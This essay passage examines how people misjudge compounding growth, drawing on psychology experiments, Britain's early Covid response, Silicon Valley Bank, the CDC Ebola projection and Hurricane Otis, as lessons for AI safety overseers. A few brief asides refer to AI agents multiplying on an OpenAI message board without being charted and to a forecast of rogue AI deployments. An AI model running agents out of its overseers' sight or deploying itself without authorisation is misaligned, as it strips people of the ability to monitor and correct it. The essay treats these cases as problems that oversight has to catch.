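The published record probably exaggerates how often forecasters underestimate AI progress. People remember the 2022 MATH result much better than the image test from the same contest, on which progress was slower than predicted. Forecasters startled by an event may also be too quick to declare themselves wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger scoring predictions from January had decided that AI had disproved one, that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. On a closer look, the case was more ambiguous. The same blogger's forecast of METR's 50% horizon, however, clearly looked too low by early March.

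Timing adds a further bias. When a question asks for the best score by 2030, a single good result in 2026 can prove a forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. Both LEAP examples are questions of this kind. Even if the panel's forecasts were too high as often as too low, the low ones would come to light first. A fair count has to wait until all the questions in a survey have closed, as they have in the 2025 survey. Its forecasts were too low on three of the five tests by more than a rounding error, or too high on one, depending on how strictly one treats RE-Bench's small gap.

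A count of three is too harsh, though, because the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Only the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench were clearly too low, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

Selection cannot explain the large misses on MATH, the olympiad and the virology test. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, might explain some of them. It is a less obvious explanation for the revenue and time-horizon forecasts, because many revenue forecasters multiplied revenue by two or three, and the median LEAP forecast for time horizons matches steady doubling every seven months. Both groups seem to have allowed for compounding but chosen too low a rate.

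## Do people misjudge compounding growth even when they are shown it?

Psychologists have tested how well people predict compounding growth since the 1970s, usually in much easier conditions than forecasters face. Participants see the growth in figures or on a graph, or read the exact rate, and only have to continue it. Most still answer far too low, an error called exponential growth bias. They do better with doubling times and logarithmic charts. AI evaluators already use both, so the bias probably affects overseers' quick judgements more than their published trends.

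### The pollution index

The best-known experiment is Wagenaar and Sagaria's, from 1975, which Teichman and Zamir describe in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). Participants saw an air pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974, as numbers or as a graph, and some had to predict the 1979 index by intuition. In one series, the index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. It grew about 2.7-fold each year, so it doubled in just over eight months, close to AISI's first estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability.

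The table continues the series in two ways. The straight-line guess adds 93 every year, which was the increase from 1973 to 1974.

| Year | Straight-line guess | Growth at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 241 | 403 |
| 1976 | 334 | 1,097 |
| 1977 | 427 | 2,981 |
| 1978 | 520 | 8,103 |
| 1979 | 613 | 22,026 |

After one year, the straight-line guess is 60% of the true figure, so someone making this mistake might not notice it. After five years, the guess is less than 3% of the true figure. In the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

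Five numbers don't prove that growth is exponential. A fourth-degree polynomial (a curve built from powers of the year up to the fourth) also passes through all five but reaches only 4,353 in 1979, so a participant could have fit the data perfectly and still counted among the 90%. But 4,353 is about a fifth of the exponential value, so this ambiguity does little to excuse the two-thirds who answered below a tenth of that value.

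### How people continue a series

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the errors with a simple formula. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people answer as if it grew by a factor of

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α is their general willingness to write down large numbers. In the 1975 results, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With α set to 1, somebody with a β of 0.20 treats a doubling time of eight months as one of about three and a half years.

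Experience with growth mainly raised α. Experienced participants gave larger numbers but were hardly better at telling fast growth from slow. So an overseer who has underestimated one fast-growing risk may learn to expect large numbers in general, and then overestimate the next risk if it grows slowly.

More data can make people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven figures (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). For the series that runs from 3 to 148, the fitted curves imply typical answers of about 780 with three figures, 440 with five and 320 with seven, while the correct answer was about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring figures, which shrink as more figures fill the same stretch. If they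 are right, a team that checks a risk every week may find its growth less alarming than a team that checks every quarter. However, the students had only 20 seconds per problem, and a team with time to fit a curve should benefit from the extra data.

People judge compounding growth considerably better when the series is inverted so that it falls. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, which continues down to 3. The median student took account of more than half of the growth rate, and about a quarter of the students answered correctly. Many growing quantities can be shown this way. For example, the average time between two crimes falls as the number of crimes grows, and an overseer could similarly chart the hours between alerts. However, the line soon gets close to the bottom of the graph, where a large proportional change is hard to see.

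Researchers disagree about why people misjudge compounding growth. Wagenaar and his colleagues believed that people recognise compounding but use too low a rate, while Gregory Jones argued that they extend a simpler curve, such as a polynomial. The distinction matters for remedies, because telling people the right rate could help if they misjudge only the rate. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, points out that the experiments done by then could not settle the question.

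### Loans, savings and misplaced confidence

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias outside the laboratory. They used American surveys that asked people to estimate the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that this cost implied. If somebody says $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the debt every month and on average owes little more than half of it. The tempting answer is 20%, because the interest is a fifth of the price. Stango and Zinman measured the bias as the gap between the stated rate and the true one.

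Households with a larger gap borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household differences. This is evidence that the error matters when people have their own money at stake. But people who understand compounding can also get the loan question wrong if they forget that the debt shrinks, so it is a less direct test than the pollution index.

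People mostly do not know that their intuition about compounding growth is poor, so they have little reason to check it with a calculator. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, both on their own and with a spreadsheet, and had too little interest in getting help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) similarly found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would help them.

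The bias varies widely from person to person. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) tested a representative sample of Americans, who were paid for accurate answers, and classed about a third as fully biased. A simple graphical aid made no difference.

### Guessing the spread of the coronavirus

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments run in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited online. In one, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7% on average, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. An overseer could similarly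 overestimate how large a risk is at first and still underestimate how fast it is growing.

In another experiment, some participants first read that American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and that people often forget that the spread accelerates. Their guesses then followed the true curve more closely than the other participants' guesses did (p = 0.003), and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019).

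In the last experiment, all participants were told the current number of cases and that cases doubled every three days, then estimated the number after 15 days. At that rate, cases would double five times, reaching 32 times the starting number. Half of the participants estimated the final number directly, while the rest worked towards it in five three-day steps. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as high. They also supported restrictions more (p = 0.024), although the p-value does not measure the size of that difference.

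Wagenaar and Timmers report that working year by year had not helped people in earlier research, because they applied the same low multiplier at every step. Those participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, whereas Lammers and colleagues supplied it and each step required only a doubling, which probably explains the different results. An overseer who knows the doubling time should therefore benefit from writing out the steps, but doing so cannot correct a wrong estimate of the rate.

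Experiments on exponential growth bias compare answers with a curve that continues unchanged, so they measure whether people understand compounding, not how well they forecast events. The United States had about 200,000 known cases at the end of March, and five more doublings would have produced 6.4 million by the middle of April. But the spread slowed, and health authorities recorded only about a tenth of that number. Participants who ignored compounding may therefore have come closer to the real figure than those who calculated correctly.

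### Percentages and doubling times

Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but to project it 30 days ahead, someone given the percentage must compound it 30 times, while someone given the doubling time needs only ten doublings. Ten doublings multiply the starting number by about 1,000.

Schonger and Sele (2021) found in *Intuition and exponential growth* that people underestimated growth much less when they read a doubling time than when they read a percentage. The bias did not disappear, even though the participants were highly educated and knew it existed. Overseers have some advantage because METR and AISI publish their trends as doubling times.

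Schonger and Sele also found that people underestimated the benefit of slowing growth even more than they underestimated growth itself. If a measure lengthens the doubling time from three days to eight, the quantity grows about 13-fold in 30 days instead of 1,000-fold. Their earlier study, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), compared each person's estimate of this benefit with the same person's estimates for fast and slow growth. Among people who saw percentages, 66% gave a benefit smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. This inconsistency was no less common among people who saw doubling times, at 76%.

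The median participant did judge the benefit correctly when asked how much time the measure would gain. A company considering a safeguard that slows a risk without stopping it might benefit from asking the same question. Staff who think only about how much harm the safeguard prevents may conclude that it is hardly worth the trouble.

### Controlling a process that responds late

Overseers also have to act on a growing risk, often with old information and countermeasures that take time to work. Three lines of research show that people make errors in such tasks even when the arithmetic is easy.

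In experiments he reviews in *Dynamic decision making* (1992), the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer put people in charge of fighting a simulated forest fire. They sent out firefighting units and received reports while the fire kept spreading. When Brehmer delayed the reports, participants did much worse, and they did little to compensate for the delay. The error is treating an old report as current. If a fire doubles every ten minutes and the report is ten minutes old, the commander needs to plan for a fire twice the reported size. The same is true of AI risks, as the lag formula shows.

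*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (John Sterman, 1989) analyses the beer distribution game, in which nothing compounds. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and each orders beer from the next one up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Customer demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week. Players nevertheless ordered far too much, built up large stocks and then almost stopped ordering. Their costs averaged about ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved, mainly because they paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. They kept ordering more to fix a shortage that their earlier orders were already going to fix.

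This mistake can make an overseer overreact. If new safeguards take three months to work, a company that sees no improvement after one month may add more and end up with restrictions it did not need. The mistake can also make an overseer underestimate danger. Someone watching OpenAI's message board in July could have done so by counting the agents already running but not those due to start.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman removed both the delay and the need to make decisions. They showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were inside, which is when departures overtake arrivals. Many chose the moment when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, as if the number of people inside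 must follow the same pattern as the flow through the door. Participants with strong technical training also made this mistake, and neither a simpler display nor a reward for correct answers did much to prevent it.

Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training environments is the kind of quantity people misread in this way. Suppose a company makes 100 environments a week and vets 60. If it cuts production to 80, a chart of new environments will show a clear improvement, but the backlog will still grow by 20 a week.

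### Do specialists make the same mistakes?

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on logarithmic charts like METR's, which makes it much easier to extend. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately, with little bias. They underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy, but less so on a logarithmic scale or if they knew more mathematics. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021), 122 people tested during the epidemic fell far short of the true values on ordinary scales but came close on logarithmic ones.

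Logarithmic charts also cause problems. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023) found that people misread the small marks between the main values on a logarithmic axis and struggled to describe what the graph showed. With an ordinary scale, about 90% of answers to questions about reading the graph were correct, but around 40% of people chose the wrong answer when comparing the curves' future growth. People underestimated the size of future growth when they saw the ordinary scale and overestimated it when they saw the logarithmic one. A manager who rarely uses logarithmic charts could therefore misread one that an evaluator reads correctly.

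The evidence on training and experience is mixed. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* describes an experiment in which people from the humanities and the formal sciences took a short lesson. The two groups did about equally well before the lesson, but those with more mathematical education learned more from it. Keren found that living with high inflation made people's estimates more realistic, though still too low. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the bias persisted among people with more mathematical skill or relevant experience. So expertise seems to reduce the error but not reliably remove it, at least when people answer by intuition.

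Whether specialists answer by intuition depends on the situation. An evaluator who publishes a doubling time has weeks to calculate it. The hard questions are which models to include and whether the trend will last, and exponential growth bias has little to do with either. OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June were more like the students, as there is no sign that anyone had charted the agents' activity for them. But better intuition about compounding would have helped them only if they were thinking about growth.

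None of these experiments tested AI safety staff, or examined whether colleagues correct one another when they can discuss an estimate. In the beer game, players could communicate only through their orders. One member who insists on doing the calculation might be enough to correct a team's estimate, but people who are confident in a wrong answer may see no reason to let a colleague check it. A useful experiment would give on-call teams a series of alert counts and a few minutes to estimate the next day's total, then compare their estimates with those of individuals working alone and of evaluators who had time to plot the data.

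## How well have epidemic advisers, bank supervisors and storm forecasters judged speed?

Unlike the people in these experiments, epidemic advisers, bank supervisors and storm forecasters have a lot at stake and special knowledge of the danger they are judging. In four well-documented cases, they already knew of the danger. Britain's scientific advisers in March 2020 thought the coronavirus was spreading about half as fast as it was. Hurricane forecasters missed the sudden strengthening of Hurricane Otis in 2023, although they have generally become better at such forecasts. At Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisors' clearest failure was doing too little about weaknesses they had already found. An alarming American projection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic assumed that people would take no further action. They did act, so nobody can say how wrong the projection was.

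### Britain in March 2020

British ministers knew how bad the Covid-19 epidemic could get but did not realise how little time they had. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), all four governments of the UK knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus.

Their scientific advice came from a committee called SAGE. The blog julesandjames (2023) reports that SAGE's minutes gave doubling times of about five to six days. According to the blog, SAGE was still underestimating the growth rate on 16 and 18 March and corrected it only on 23 March, the day the government imposed a lockdown. The blog is severely critical of SAGE, but its claim rests on dated minutes, and the BBC reports that key advisers have since admitted to the Inquiry that they underestimated the speed of transmission.

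Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated from confirmed cases across Europe that Covid-19 had a doubling time of about three days before social distancing slowed its spread. The published version gives a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days, compared with the five to seven days that dominated the early literature. Many of those early estimates relied on small amounts of data from Wuhan.

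The difference mattered because countermeasures took so long to show any effect. People needed several days to fall ill and several more to become sick enough for hospital, and at that stage the UK tested people with symptoms only if they needed hospital care. Pellis and colleagues put the delay at about nine days. The government asked people with symptoms to isolate themselves on 13 March, and for nine days afterwards daily confirmed cases kept rising, to about eight times their earlier level. In the notation of the lag formula,

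2^(9/3) = 8, but 2^(9/5.5) ≈ 3.1

so an adviser who believed in a doubling time of five and a half days would have expected cases to grow about threefold. Hospitals that prepared for three times as many patients would have been short by a factor of more than two. Doubling a hospital's capacity, as Pellis and colleagues point out, gained it only three days.

The first sign of an effect from distancing took nine days to appear. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures are driven by transmission network structure* found that in five badly hit regions, from Wuhan to Los Angeles, new cases peaked one and a half to three weeks after distancing began, and hospital occupancy peaked after about a month. *Long time frames to detect the impact of changing COVID-19 measures* estimated that in British Columbia it took 26 days before anyone could judge the strength of distancing from reported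 cases. A government that waited to see whether one measure had worked before adding another could see cases double several times in the meantime.

The advisers also underestimated how many people already had the virus. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than they had thought. If it was four times higher, they had missed two doublings, or six days of growth. The two errors multiply. Someone who started from a quarter of the true number and expected threefold growth in nine days, when the real growth was eightfold, would predict about a tenth of the true figure.

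### Could the advisers have known, and would it have mattered?

Pellis and colleagues had data up to 29 March, so they knew more than SAGE did in mid-March. But their argument doesn't depend on sophisticated models. As with METR's task times, a constant error, such as recording only one case in ten, leaves the doubling time unchanged. Growth can easily look slower than it is, for example when testing falls behind, but it can't easily look faster for more than a few days. Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend less on testing, were doubling every two to three days, and Italy had locked down on 9 March. An adviser who plotted the Italian figures in mid-March would have had good reason to doubt the five-to-six-day estimate, though doing so would have meant trusting a few weeks of foreign data over most of the published research.

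It is less certain that a correct doubling time would have changed the decision. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry found the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March. Scientific experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment, and a better estimate of the growth rate would not have removed that reluctance.

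The doubling time did matter for the government's plan, which until mid-March was to apply restrictions short of a lockdown precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, has since told the Inquiry that the scientists were "wrong" to think this possible. With cases doubling every three days, a restriction that comes three days late lets the wave grow twice as large, and nobody can see the mistake for another nine days. With a doubling time of nearly six days, the plan would still have been risky, but somewhat more likely to work.

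The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling that estimated this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, from barristers who represent bereaved families, gives this as 48% of deaths in the first wave. If infections had doubled every three days during that week, locking down at its start would have prevented about 80% of the infections and deaths that followed. A 48% reduction instead corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days. The spread had probably already slowed because the government advised people on 16 March to keep their distance and whole households to isolate.

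The modelled figure is open to dispute. UnHerd (2025) objects that the Inquiry refused to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affect mortality. Readers who doubt that lockdowns save lives could still accept that speed mattered, because the Inquiry also concluded that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

### How wide were the experts' ranges?

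For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict four numbers about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The lockdown was already in force, and the speed of the first wave was no longer in doubt. The experts worked in fields such as epidemiology and statistics. For each number, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

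On average, about three of the experts' four ranges should have contained the answer, but fewer than two did. The experts substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would become. The public did even worse, including the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test, so skill with numbers alone cannot explain the experts' advantage.

The experts were all predicting the same epidemic, and they had to guess what governments would do over the following eight months. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments paid enough attention to a possible second wave, so an expert who expected them to prepare for one would have predicted too few deaths. The result is better evidence that the experts were overconfident about the epidemic's final size than that they misjudged its speed.

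Other surveys found a similar pattern. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British health workers questioned in March 2020 underestimated the scale and duration of the pandemic, though less than other people did. When researchers have compared people with mathematical models, neither has been consistently more accurate. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three earlier studies in which people tended to predict case numbers better than models did. In the two of these that concerned COVID-19, however, a combination of models predicted deaths better than people did. A likely reason is that most of next week's deaths will be among people who are already ill, so a model can calculate them, whereas next week's cases depend on what people decide to do.

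### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the US government's insurance limit, so customers had reason to withdraw early if they suspected trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. By the usual figures, customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

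The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the bank failed. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. He blamed the bank's board and managers first, but concluded that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, and that they did too little to make it fix the ones they had found. The bank is usually said to have had 31 open supervisory findings, meaning formal demands to correct a problem, when it failed. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that supervisors had recorded clear mismanagement months before the collapse but had not appreciated how critical the risks had become.

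Those conclusions concern the bank's weakness and the supervisors' response to it, and they would hold even if the run had taken a month. According to its preface, the Federal Reserve's review covers 2017 to 8 March 2023, the day before the withdrawals. The review is therefore much better evidence of how supervisors judged the bank than of how fast they thought a run could happen.

Supervisors seem to have had little reason to expect such a fast run. The big American bank runs of 2008 had taken days or weeks, but customers could now move millions from a phone, so an estimate based on those runs would have been far too slow. However, no forecast by the supervisors is on record, so some of them may have expected a fast run, or they may never have considered the question.

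Knowing how fast the run would move probably wouldn't have helped supervisors once it had begun. Expected withdrawals more than doubled from one day to the next, while getting a bank to correct a supervisory finding takes months. Knowing the speed would have been more useful before the run. A bank that expects to lose its deposits over several weeks can arrange emergency loans after the trouble starts, but one that might lose them in two days has to arrange the loans beforehand. Supervisors who had taken the possibility of a two-day run seriously might also have been less patient about the open findings.

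The supervisors also misjudged how far the damage would spread. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, reports that the review faulted the Federal Reserve for not anticipating the threat that the bank's failure would pose to the wider financial system. This mistake is separate from misjudging speed, because a supervisor could correctly predict the timing of a run and still underestimate its wider effects.

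Barr attributed part of the weak response to policy. One of his four main conclusions, as bankregblog notes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, was that a shift in supervisory stance had lowered standards. Banks of this size also faced lighter capital and liquidity requirements than the largest banks. But according to a passage of the review quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

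### The Ebola projection

In September 2014 Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the best-known forecast of the West African Ebola epidemic. They projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. The two countries had recorded fewer than 20,000 by that date.

The projection assumed no further intervention and no change in people's behaviour. It fairly reflected the trend at the time. In *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak in West Africa*, Althaus (2014) estimated that each case in Liberia led to about 1.6 more, with no decline in that number by the end of August. Then governments and aid organisations sent help, communities changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the epidemic slowed. By 21 November,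 when Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) published *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, West Africa had about 13,200 cases, some 6,500 of them in Liberia.

It is tempting to subtract the result from the projection and call the difference an error. But the difference has two parts:

projected − recorded = (projected − cases without further action) + (cases without further action − recorded)

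The first bracket is the error in the forecast, and the second is the effect of what people did. We know only their sum, which is about 530,000 cases. If the CDC was exactly right, further action prevented all 530,000. If inaction would have led to 100,000 cases, its forecast was too high by 450,000 and action prevented about 80,000. The recorded cases fit both possibilities equally well, so we can't grade the forecast with a plain score such as the Brier score, which would require the forecast's condition to hold.

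Something people did must have slowed the epidemic, because it had not run out of people to infect. Montserrado County, which contains Liberia's capital, had 1.5 million inhabitants and about half the country's reported cases, yet only about one in 460 of its people had a recorded infection when Nyenswah and colleagues wrote. Some of the slowing would have happened without any official programme, because people who see their neighbours die tend to become careful. The CDC left this out by assuming that behaviour would not change.

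Forecasts of an epidemic's speed also depend on assumptions about who meets whom. *Understanding Ebola* lists three estimates of how many people each case infected in Sierra Leone, ranging from 1.4 to 2.53. The lowest, which it describes as possibly more accurate, comes from a model in which people mostly meet the same small circle instead of mixing at random. In the tenth round of infection, one initial case would lead to more than 10,000 new cases at the highest estimate and 29 at the lowest. A projection several months ahead could therefore be hundreds of times too high because it was based on random mixing.

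The modellers also had trouble recognising when growth had ended, and were too pessimistic about Liberia and too optimistic about Sierra Leone. On 31 October, in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) still saw growth in the region, with some evidence of slowing in Liberia. On 20 November, the day before Nyenswah and colleagues reported the decline, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) noted in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase or is the 2014 Ebola Epidemic Slowing Down?* that different models gave different answers for Liberia. A later reconstruction, *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, dates the turn in Liberia to about mid-October. It estimates that each case in Sierra Leone was still infecting nearly two others until late December, although Althaus had thought the outbreak there might have levelled off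 by the end of July.

A forecaster who wants credit for a conditional warning can also forecast what will happen if people act, or predict the next two weeks, before new measures can have much effect. Like the CDC's forecast, Ajeya Cotra's forecast about rogue deployments is conditional, so if it does not come true, she may have been wrong or companies may have acted on the warning.

### Hurricane Otis

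Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first mentioned the disturbance that became Hurricane Otis 180 hours before it developed into a tropical cyclone, and they gave it a high chance of doing so 138 hours ahead. But they did not anticipate how fast it would strengthen, as Reinhart and Reinhart (2024) describe in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Otis*. On 24 October 2023 the storm's winds began to rise from 55 knots, and 21 hours later they had reached 145 knots. Only one hurricane in the centre's eastern Pacific records had strengthened faster. Otis hit Acapulco that night as a storm of the highest category, killing at least 52 people and causing $12–16 billion of damage.

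About 24 hours before Hurricane Otis made landfall, the centre was forecasting a tropical storm with winds of 70 miles per hour, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification*. Winds at landfall were estimated at the time to be 165 miles per hour. Because destructive potential rises with the cube of wind speed, the actual storm had about 13 times the destructive potential of the one forecast.

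Mexico issued a hurricane watch for Acapulco 33 hours before Hurricane Otis's dangerous winds reached the city, and a warning 21 hours before. But the forecast that accompanied the warning was for the weakest category of hurricane, which a family might sensibly sit out at home. "It's a big difference between a hurricane and a Category Four or Five hurricane," Mike Brennan, director of the US National Hurricane Center, said in Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023).

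The centre measures its forecasts against a simple statistical baseline, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The table gives the average errors in wind speed, in knots.

| Hours ahead | NHC's error for Otis | Baseline's error for Otis | NHC's usual error, 2018–22 |
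|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 29.5 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| 48 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 41.5 | 14.3 |

At 48 hours, the forecasts for Otis were much worse than the baseline, with a skill of minus 72%. At 24 hours, the forecasters did no better than the baseline, and their error was more than three times their usual error. These averages come from a handful of forecasts for a single storm. Most of the computer models available to the forecasters did even worse. Some global models had shown Otis possibly falling apart, because they predicted stronger wind shear (a change of wind with height, which tears storms apart) than it met.

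As with the coronavirus, part of the problem was that forecasters misjudged the current situation. Satellite-based estimates put the winds at 18:00 UTC on 24 October between 60 and 90 knots, when they were probably about 100. An Air Force aircraft then flew into the storm and found winds near 110 knots, as the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) records, and a central pressure that dropped by about 10 millibars between two passes. By midnight UTC the forecasters had raised the expected peak to 140 knots in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023), within 5 knots of the final estimate. The flight's measurements had largely corrected the forecast, but Otis made landfall less than seven hours later.

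### Are forecasts of sudden strengthening getting better?

Models have become better at predicting rapid intensification, which meteorologists define as an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's winds within 24 hours. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center*, found that from 1991 to about 2015 no model that gave a single forecast was useful for predicting it, because all of them missed nearly all the cases, raised too many false alarms, or both. Since then, these models have shown some ability. Moskaitis, Doyle and Stern (2024), in *The Performance of Operational Regional Dynamical Model Forecasts of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification*, report that regional models now predict it about as often as it happens but still fail on some storms, such as Hurricane Otis.

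To score these forecasts, the centre divides the number of correct forecasts of rapid intensification by the total number of times that it either happened or appeared in a forecast:

score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The formula deliberately excludes correct predictions that a storm will not intensify rapidly. In the Atlantic in 2025, rapid intensification occurred in about 10% of the cases forecast, so a forecaster who never predicted it would have been right about 90% of the time but scored zero. A safety team that dismisses every alert will likewise look highly accurate if most alerts are false.

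Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that, by this measure, the centre's forecasters beat the models for the storms that strengthened rapidly from 2023 to 2025. In the eastern Pacific, where Otis formed, the forecasters still tended to predict too little strengthening.

The 2025 season also shows why a baseline is useful. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, and the centre's errors in wind speed were above their five-year average at every range, and 40–50% above it from 60 hours onwards. The baseline's errors rose by as much as 90%, so the storms were much harder to predict than usual. Measured against it, the forecasters' skill stayed close to its record despite the larger errors. In the eastern Pacific the centre set records for accuracy at 48 and 72 hours, but the storms there were easier to predict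 than normal.

Forecast accuracy varied from storm to storm. Forecasts for Hurricane Melissa gave "exceptional lead time" for its rapid intensification before it struck Jamaica, according to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, which has an interest in publicising successes. The forecasters made large errors on Humberto while it was strengthening rapidly, and on Jerry, which did not strengthen as they had predicted.

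Forecasters have improved far more at predicting where storms will go than how strong they will become. In the Atlantic, errors in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, while errors in predicting its wind speed have fallen only modestly. The same forecasters make both predictions, with the same data and yearly scoring, but they still find it harder to predict how quickly a storm will strengthen than where it is heading.

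### What lets forecasters improve

Storm forecasters get a lot of practice. The centre issues a forecast every six hours for every active storm, and each forecast covers several points in time up to five days ahead. In 2025 it issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific. By contrast, a bank supervisor may never see a run on a bank they supervise, and most epidemic advisers had never faced anything like the coronavirus.

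Storm forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right, within a day or so for a forecast of tomorrow's winds. Epidemic advisers in 2020 had to wait at least nine days to see the effect of a measure, and by then the government had usually introduced another one, which made it hard to tell their effects apart. Bank supervisors may have the most difficulty learning from their judgments, because a finding can stay open for years without any consequence. Everyone involved then comes to see it as minor, even if it later proves serious.

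Practice and feedback were evidently not enough. Forecasters had plenty of both between 1991 and 2015, but they had no single-forecast model that was useful for predicting rapid intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues credit the later improvement to better hurricane models and a better understanding of the science. Those models use the physics of the atmosphere to calculate how a storm will develop, so they can predict a sudden change that does not appear in the storm's recent past. Epidemic models similarly use the way infection passes from person to person, but their results depend heavily on how people behave, as the Ebola estimates show.

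AI models learn from decades of past weather, and with enough examples they may not need to contain the physics. In 2025 the centre used such models in its daily work for the first time. Google DeepMind's model predicted the positions of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead slightly better than the official forecasts did, and it was about as good on wind speed at most lead times.

Published scores seem to help people decide how far to trust a mild forecast. For more than twenty years, they showed that no forecaster could predict rapid intensification. Epidemiologists have tried something comparable. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected numerical forecasts that others could check. The forecasts came from disease modellers in 13 surveys between February and May 2020, when there were few public predictions from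 computer models. Neither SAGE nor the Federal Reserve seems to have kept a public score of this kind.

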